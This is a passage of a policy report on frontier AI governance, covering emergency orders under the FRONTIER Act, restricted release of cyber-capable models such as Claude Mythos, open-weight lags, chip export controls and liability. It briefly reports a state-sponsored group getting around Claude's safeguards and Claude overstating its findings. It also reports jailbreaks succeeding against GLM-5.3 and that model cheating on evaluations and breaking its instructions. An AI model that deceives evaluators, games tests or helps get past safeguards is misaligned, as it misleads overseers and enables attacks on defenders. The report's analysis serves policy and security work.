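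These cases show that officials may use power over AI companies for other purposes, which is a reason not to give them more. They also show that officials already have some of this power without the deadlines and written findings in the FRONTIER Act, which is an argument for the bill. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could get around this limit by citing foreign policy or procurement as the reason instead.

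Opponents argue that blocking American models would give China the lead without removing the danger. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, since research would continue in authoritarian states. This objection matters most for harms that a foreign model could cause just as easily, and less for a loss of control inside an American company, which a suspension could prevent whatever Chinese developers were doing.

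An order also need not stop research. The Secretary could forbid public release but let vetted users or the developer's own researchers keep working with the model. The harm to America's lead would then come mostly from the developer losing revenue and customer feedback. If the order stopped development, each 90-day renewal could delay the developer's progress by up to three months.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about small but capable models, foreign or American. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it. If models below the threshold became dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Winter and Bullock found the same weakness in SB 1047.

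### Radical optionality

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock argued that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now but avoid burdensome rules until the need becomes clear. They call this "radical optionality" because they think governments should spend almost unlimited money and political effort on it.

The argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the necessary institutions take years to build, so governments have to start before the danger is obvious.

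The recommended measures include reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, better security for model parameters and higher pay for government experts. Winter and Bullock also favour rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. They warn that early detailed rules often fail, citing a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Laws are also hard to reverse, and Congress passed only 27 in 2023.

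The blocking example helps show the value of capacity. If each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, blocking yields a net benefit of $30.5 billion per 100 models with the original test and $43.1 billion with the better one. If the chance is only 0.1%, blocking does more harm than good with the original test but yields a net benefit of $2.6 billion with the better one. Better testing therefore improves the outcome under both assumptions, as the strategy is supposed to do.

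Winter and Bullock's case for nearly unlimited spending is less convincing. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would still be worth its cost. That reasoning would justify funding almost any programme, and it gives no way to choose between two that need the same scarce experts. They also overlook the possibility that a well-funded agency will defend bad rules because its own role depends on them.

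The main objection to the strategy is that the rules may come too late. If Congress waits for clear evidence before authorising emergency orders, it may have to write and pass a law during the emergency. Winter and Bullock cite the slowness of Congress as a reason to avoid premature rules, but it is also a reason to settle the legal authority early. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one.

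Winter and Bullock left expanded emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. That concern is serious, but under their plan officials might have excellent tests and still have no lawful way to stop a developer that ignored the results. Congress could fill this gap by passing conditional rules in advance, with a narrow trigger and prompt court review. An expiry date for the power itself would be another safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would limit the length of each order but leave the Secretary's authority in place indefinitely.

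## Limits on access to models that can carry out cyberattacks

In most cases, developers still decide for themselves who can use a model with strong hacking skills. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that build or protect important software. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training to try to reduce its hacking skills.

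### How a head start protects software

Attackers can exploit a software flaw until the people running the software install a patch. If defenders get a flaw-finding model first, they can patch flaws that attackers have not yet found. Their head start lasts until attackers can download or otherwise access an equally capable model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model reveals 8,000 flaws and that defenders halve the number of unpatched flaws every two months. The share left when the head start ends is:

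share left = (1/2)^(head start ÷ halving time)

With a six-month head start, the number of flaws halves three times, leaving one eighth, or 1,000. A two-month head start leaves half, or 4,000. The table also includes a case in which patching is four times slower.

| Halving time | Left after a 2-month head start | Left after a 6-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8 months | 84% | 59% |

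When patching is slow, speeding it up can help more than extending the restriction. If the unpatched share halves every eight months, a two-month head start leaves 84% unpatched. Speeding up patching so that the share halves every two months lowers that to 50%, while extending the head start to six months at the slower pace lowers it only to 59%.

The formula treats all flaws alike, although an attacker may need only one to get in. It also leaves out flaws in new code and old flaws that only a later, stronger model can find.

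### Who received Claude Mythos and what they found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April, and many partners had already used it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

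Access then widened in stages. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including many in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month, it released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which handled those requests itself.

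In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced more indirect access, which let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches but not give it other instructions. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The newest version was still reserved for vetted organisations in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, so the public has never had the unblocked model.

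The head start was much shorter than the restriction. In August, only four to five months after the Glasswing announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could also build complete exploits (working attacks on a flaw) by itself. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but Zhipu had one within two or three.

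Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in that time. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Patching was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

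Anthropic also publishes a running count of all the flaws it reports to open-source projects, including minor ones. As of 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had been patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled to almost 4,500.

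Even if all 532 new patches fixed flaws reported before 22 May, about 65% of the flaws unpatched on that date would still have been unpatched more than five months later. At that rate, the halving time is roughly eight months or more, and a five-month head start leaves about two thirds of the flaws unpatched.

The true pace of patching may be faster, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement and some unchecked reports may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company stopped counting many duplicates in November, so the May total may be too high. However, a published patch protects users only after they install it.

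Companies can patch their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The average for open source does not show the large difference between organisations with security staff and projects without any.

Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the restriction achieved much. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the company did not alter the record. VulnCheck, a security company, used this record to show that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

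The independent evidence only partly supports Schneier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But a test of whole attacks does not show how many flaws only Mythos could have found. If public models could have found most of the same flaws, so could attackers using them, and withholding Mythos gained defenders less time.

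The restriction also left out most defenders. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, yet only about 200 organisations had access. Their access depended on decisions by one company and one government. When US export controls covered Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone, including defenders.

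### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier K3 model much more reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

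Moonshot then tested the released model against a version trained with the removed material. In each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

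The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because writing an exploit relies heavily on general programming skill. Moonshot left that skill in the model, which scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

An attacker might make up for the lost skill by trying more often. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, an 81% success rate over three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt. A fourth attempt would raise the total to 89%, almost as high as the untrimmed model's score. Real tasks vary, and the model may fail some however often it tries, so this calculation probably understates the effect of the removal. Attackers could also train the model on security material again, since they have its parameters.

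Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with models already available. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open-weight releases to push hacking ability beyond that of existing models. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the released version did not beat the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, though the untrimmed version would have.

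Moonshot's argument about marginal risk is reasonable if the scores are right. But Moonshot chose the test and ran it on both its own model and its competitor's. Its principle also lets the permitted level of danger rise whenever another company releases a stronger model. Closed models with safeguards are also an odd baseline for a model whose users can remove its safeguards.

Moonshot published a direct comparison of a model with and without a safety measure, which developers rarely do. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the weights became public on 4 November, so outsiders can now test the released model, but not the version without the safety measure, which Moonshot has not released.

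### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The length of any head start depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also cites outside data that put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

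Closed models improve quickly, so a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in skill. AISI measures cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

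The gap also varies greatly by test. When Kimi K3 came out in July, developers in blind comparisons preferred it to every leading US model for designing web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But a joint government evaluation found it far behind at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The last row of the table, on the later GLM-5.3, comes from *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

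| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 tasks | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Attacking a simulated company network | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 on average | Best US models: step 28.5 on average |
| Building exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |

In July, the Chrome result suggested a long head start. GLM-5.3 arrived about a month later and nearly matched Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had a newer model by then. Governments and companies should therefore plan for the shortest plausible lag on the skill that worries them most, rather than for a single average lag. Based on this record, the shortest plausible lag is about four months.

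### Cyber tests and real attacks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude carried out most of the operation, though it sometimes overstated its findings. The group got around the safeguards of a closed model, but Anthropic could still see the activity and ban the accounts.

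There is less evidence of harm from open-weight models. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His finding is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often discover intrusions late. Someone who runs a model on their own computers also leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

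A model that scores well on tests may still fail in a real attack. AISI and CAISI's simulated company network has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into fully. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it started with access to the network, and it faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers had also made sure a route to the target existed. The Chrome test gives the model a known flaw, so it does not measure whether the model can find one.

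Tests can also understate the danger. Evaluators limit how much text a model may process, but a well-funded group can pay for more, and a skilled hacker can help a model when it gets stuck. Cheating also makes test results less certain. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks. Pogorelec also reports that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

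Disruption can follow even when AI helps defenders find a serious problem, as the PHP flaws of October 2026 show. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers who audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

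By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). If website owners had patched at the faster pace in the invented example, halving the number of vulnerable sites every two months, about 94% would still have been vulnerable after those five days. A head start of several months helps little if the news leaks before a patch is ready, or if most users take weeks to install it.

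The outcome was better than many people had feared, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. Emergency action by large sites may have prevented attacks, and some intrusions may still be unknown. The defenders also did not need Mythos to find the flaws, so restricting one company's model would not have stopped attackers from finding them with another.

### The case for and against restricting open weights

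The US government considered restricting open model weights before models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but did not rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

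That was a sensible conclusion for the models of 2024. GLM-5.3 is the kind of development the NTIA wanted the government to watch for, but monitoring can support a restriction only if officials see the results before the weights become public. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

Open weights also have large benefits. Users can run a model on their own machines, adapt it, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes their account. Researchers can study it directly. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Moonshot says open models help more organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review.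 Those organisations may include the open-source maintainers whom Anthropic's programme could not reach quickly.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and his company sells the chips that run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution, and open models compete with his products. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* describes the cyber danger as a story that a few developers of closed models have promoted, but AISI shares the concern and has no model to sell.

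Safeguards are the clearest technical difference between models with downloadable parameters and those without. Anyone with a model's parameters can train it further to comply with harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor conversations or block users when the model runs on someone else's computer. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's model, but government evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

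Closed models can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing safeguards that works on almost any request, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic can fix such a weakness for all users at once, which is not possible for a model with open weights. Forecasts of biological risk that assume closed models with safeguards may therefore be too optimistic.

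A restriction in one country may change little. The open-weight models that have caused the most concern about hacking, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models, are all Chinese. Suppose an American company is about to publish a model's weights and a Chinese company will publish an equally capable model a month later. An American ban would give defenders one more month to patch flaws before attackers could use such a model. If the number of unpatched flaws halves every two months, attackers would find about 29% fewer of them. If the Chinese model is already available, the ban gives defenders no extra time, and American researchers and businesses that need open weights must use foreign models.

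American policy could affect Chinese developers less directly, for example through their chip supply or by making distillation harder. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, even a release with safeguards can shorten a head start, because competitors can copy general skills useful for hacking. Anthropic tries to detect such copying and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model.

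China also has its own reasons to limit these tools. In October, it proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting AI tools that find software flaws, citing risks to its infrastructure and government systems. The proposal could have a large effect if China treated publishing a model's weights as an export, but Chinese developers would then lose some of the foreign users they have gained by releasing their models openly.

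A shared delay would sacrifice less than a permanent ban. Developers could agree to publish weights only after outsiders had tested the model and defenders had used it for a set time. Moonshot already releases its models in two steps, first as an online service and then as weights. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. For K3.1 Pro, the two steps were 12 days apart, which was enough time for a few tests but far too little for most maintainers to patch the vulnerabilities the model could find.

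## Export controls on AI chips

Limits on computing power are meant to slow Chinese developers before they have a powerful model to release. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### How a chip shortage could reduce risk

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and a few American companies design the best ones. Ideas and data cross borders easily, but chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that computing power is therefore the only input to AI that policy can withhold for long.

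A developer with fewer chips should reach each dangerous capability later. In the meantime, the leading country can strengthen its defences, or slow its own riskiest research without being overtaken. It can also offer access to chips in return for limits on how the other side develops AI. The last two uses conflict, because the United States can bargain with chips only if it is willing to sell them, and selling them shortens the delay.

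The US government has mostly justified the controls on grounds other than safety. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes their aim as constraining the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. The controls could achieve that without improving safety, for example if American companies used their whole lead to race one another.

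### US rules from 2022 to the 2026 defence bill

The October 2022 rules covered chips above certain performance limits, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, then developed the H20, a weaker chip that complied. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

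The Biden administration issued a broader rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion, in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The Trump administration later approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. According to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules on 31 May 2026 to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries.

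Congress may soon write some of the limits into law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three chip bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the government still licenses case by case, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

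The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where chips are, to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would require the government either to persuade allies to close gaps in their controls on chip-making machines or to impose its own controls. It mainly targets immersion lithography equipment, which prints circuits on chips and which some Chinese factories can still buy. 홍 (2026) reports in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* that the defence bill exempts foreign companies' factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK.

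In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed from the defence bill. Support for the new bills grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about chips diverted to China. The bills' progress is therefore better evidence of distrust of Nvidia than of new findings about whether the controls work.

### How many chips China obtains

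The safety argument for export controls holds only if the controls reduce the number of chips that Chinese developers obtain, having fewer chips makes their models less capable, and someone uses the resulting lead for safety.

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. The table's figures for legal H20 sales and smuggling come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The figures for Huawei and the H200 come from a forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. The cloud estimate comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* and the total from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

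| What the analysts counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales, 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's expected production in 2026 | About 390,000 |
| H200 sales allowed under the US cap | Up to 900,000 |
| Chips rented through the cloud | 670,000 to 9 million |
| All computing power available to China, including cloud | 2.8 million (1.8 million to 4.8 million) |

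The rows overlap and cover different periods, so they do not add up to the total.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first added up allegations of diverted chips from indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handled. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The two methods are partly independent, but the second borrows heavily from an earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

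Smuggling allegations alone cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. The company denies wrongdoing. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over alleged shipments worth $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore (*5G CATS* (2026)).

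Nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If every allegation were true and all the chips had arrived, the total number of smuggled chips would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. Trade records give some independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

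China makes far fewer chips than it needs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimates that the memory shortage limits Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 of its main chips in 2026. If each has 60% of an H100's performance, the figure given in the forum post, that is 150,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the number in the table.

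Chinese use of cloud computing is the largest unknown. Chinese companies can legally rent the most powerful American chips in other countries, and IFP reports that the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. The upper bound of 9 million is the number of chips commercially available to rent, so Chinese use is unlikely to be that high.

IFP estimates that the United States and its suppliers produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but that the United States has access to only about ten times as much as China because of legal sales, smuggling, cloud rental and weak enforcement against foreign chip factories. Epoch AI's customs data imply a similar ratio, with 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China.

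The controls are not the only reason for this gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even in a free market.

### From fewer chips to a delay

A simple formula turns a shortage of chips into a delay. Let k be the leader's computing power divided by the rival's. Let g be the factor by which the rival's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, so it doubles if a company doubles its chips or finds a way to get the same result with half the computation. After t years the rival's effective compute has grown by a factor of g^t, and it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = k. This gives:

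delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

With a tenfold disadvantage, the delay is 1 year if g is 10 and about 2.1 years if g is 3. The table gives the delay for other values.

| Compute disadvantage (k) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If China's supply grew at that rate and algorithms became three times as efficient each year (an assumed figure), g would be 7.5 (2.5 × 3), and a tenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of about 14 months.

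IFP puts the actual American lead at about 8 months, and tests of hacking skill have found an even shorter lag for some open-weight models. The formula gives 8 months only if g is about 32. More likely, Chinese developers catch up partly in ways the formula omits.

Under this formula, closing one gap in the controls lengthens the delay by less than the gap's size suggests. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Without them, a tenfold disadvantage would have been fifteenfold, which adds only about two months to the 12-month delay if g is 10. Similarly, if China would have had a threefold disadvantage without any controls, the controls account for about 6 of the 12 months.

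Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the most important omission. It lets a company avoid much of the reinforcement learning that the stronger model's developer needed chips to do. IFP cites a US industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this would add about 7 months to the American lead. If g is 10, that is equivalent to making China's compute disadvantage almost four times larger. The companies behind the estimate would benefit from a crackdown, and nobody has measured the effect directly.

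Chips still matter to companies that use distillation. IFP points out that a small model learns less from a large one than a bigger model would, so a company that cannot train large models gains less from copying them. Theft of a model's parameters would undermine export controls more than distillation does, because it would eliminate the delay for that model.

National totals can also mislead, because a country with a tenth of the chips could concentrate them on one project, while American companies divide theirs among competing projects and hundreds of millions of users. So far, though, China's largest sites also seem to be far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

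The formula also treats g as fixed, but a chip shortage may slow progress on algorithms because researchers need chips for experiments. If AI systems take over much of that research, the country with more chips could pull further ahead. Even after a rival trains an equally capable model, a shortage limits how many copies it can run. That limit may matter more to an army than to a small group of hackers.

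### Why analysts disagree about the controls

IFP calls the controls on chip-making machines "highly effective", but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes that chip controls have done little to maintain a durable advantage. It cites DeepSeek's success with H800s (weakened chips that Nvidia made for China) and a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents.

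The two assessments partly measure different things. IFP counts chips, while its critics look at the quality of models and how vigorously the affected companies have responded. China could easily have both few chips and good models. Higher research spending is also weak evidence of success, since a company that loses a supplier may have to pay to reinvent what it used to buy. A more efficient algorithm doesn't necessarily close the gap either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that developers with more computing power can usually apply the same improvement to larger models.

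The most important disagreement is about how fast China can replace the chips it cannot buy. If Huawei could match Nvidia within two or three years, the controls would delay China only briefly and leave Nvidia facing a strong competitor. Based on the production estimates, Huawei is unlikely to catch up before 2028. It plans to release a chip comparable to the H200 only at the end of 2027, so selling H200s gives Chinese developers that performance almost two years earlier.

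Supporters of chip sales reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology, because developers who use Nvidia's chips also write for Nvidia's software and do less to improve Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives this argument some support. It describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. But China restricted H20 imports just as the United States reopened sales, which suggests that its government is willing to give up some chips to end the dependence anyway. Shortages of memory and equipment also limit Huawei's production more than a lack of customers does, so for the next few years additional American sales would mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

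The last dispute is about the revenue that companies lose to export controls and could otherwise spend on research. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s in about a year. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). A shortage of money is plainly not holding back Nvidia's research. While demand exceeds supply, the company can also sell most of the chips withheld from China to other buyers. The cost of the controls could rise if the AI boom ended, and it may already be higher for makers of chip-making machines.

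### Whether anyone uses the lead for safety

IFP says that with a larger lead over China, American companies "could then shift" computing power from automated AI research to safety research and commercial uses. It gives no example of a company that has done so because China was further behind.

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to an example of an AI company using the American lead to slow down for safety. Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos Preview while giving cyber defenders access to it, and a shorter lead would have left them less time before a Chinese model caught up. But Anthropic continued its research and trained stronger models during the delay.

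Other evidence suggests that a lead over China may not make American developers more cautious. Four leading American developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and some cited competition as a reason. Their closest competitors are mostly one another, which chip controls do not slow. A company eight months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of an American rival would still have a strong reason to hurry.

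A longer lead can help even if no company slows down, because it gives hospitals and power companies more time to prepare for Chinese models. This protects only against dangers from China, not against an American company losing control of its own model. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should build up its resilience in any case, and they warn that belief in a decisive first-mover advantage is driving a dangerous race.

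The safety benefit alone may not justify the controls if they are expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that they cost American companies $10 billion a year in profit and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The controls would break even only if they lowered the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which would mean eliminating the risk entirely if the baseline were 1%. If the companies could sell nearly all the chips elsewhere and lost only $1 billion a year, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

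Developers could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how much of their computing power goes to safety research. If that share rose and fell with the lead over China, the argument for a lead would have some support. The leading companies use more computing power to develop their next models than to run existing models for the public, and outsiders cannot see how much of it goes to making the new models safe.

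## Liability and insurance for AI harms

Liability leaves a developer free to decide how much to spend on safety but makes it pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care in advance, and no regulator has to know which precautions work best. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, its expected liability is $10 million a year. A precaution that halves that chance, such as a better classifier, a more secure server or a delayed release, is worth up to $5 million a year to the company.

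### What a claimant must prove

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), that the developer breached this duty, and that the breach caused the loss. The developer will probably blame the criminals. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable, and the developer's own published tests of the model's hacking ability could help show that it was.

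Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. But a product claim often requires the claimant to identify a design defect, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that this may be impossible for an AI system.

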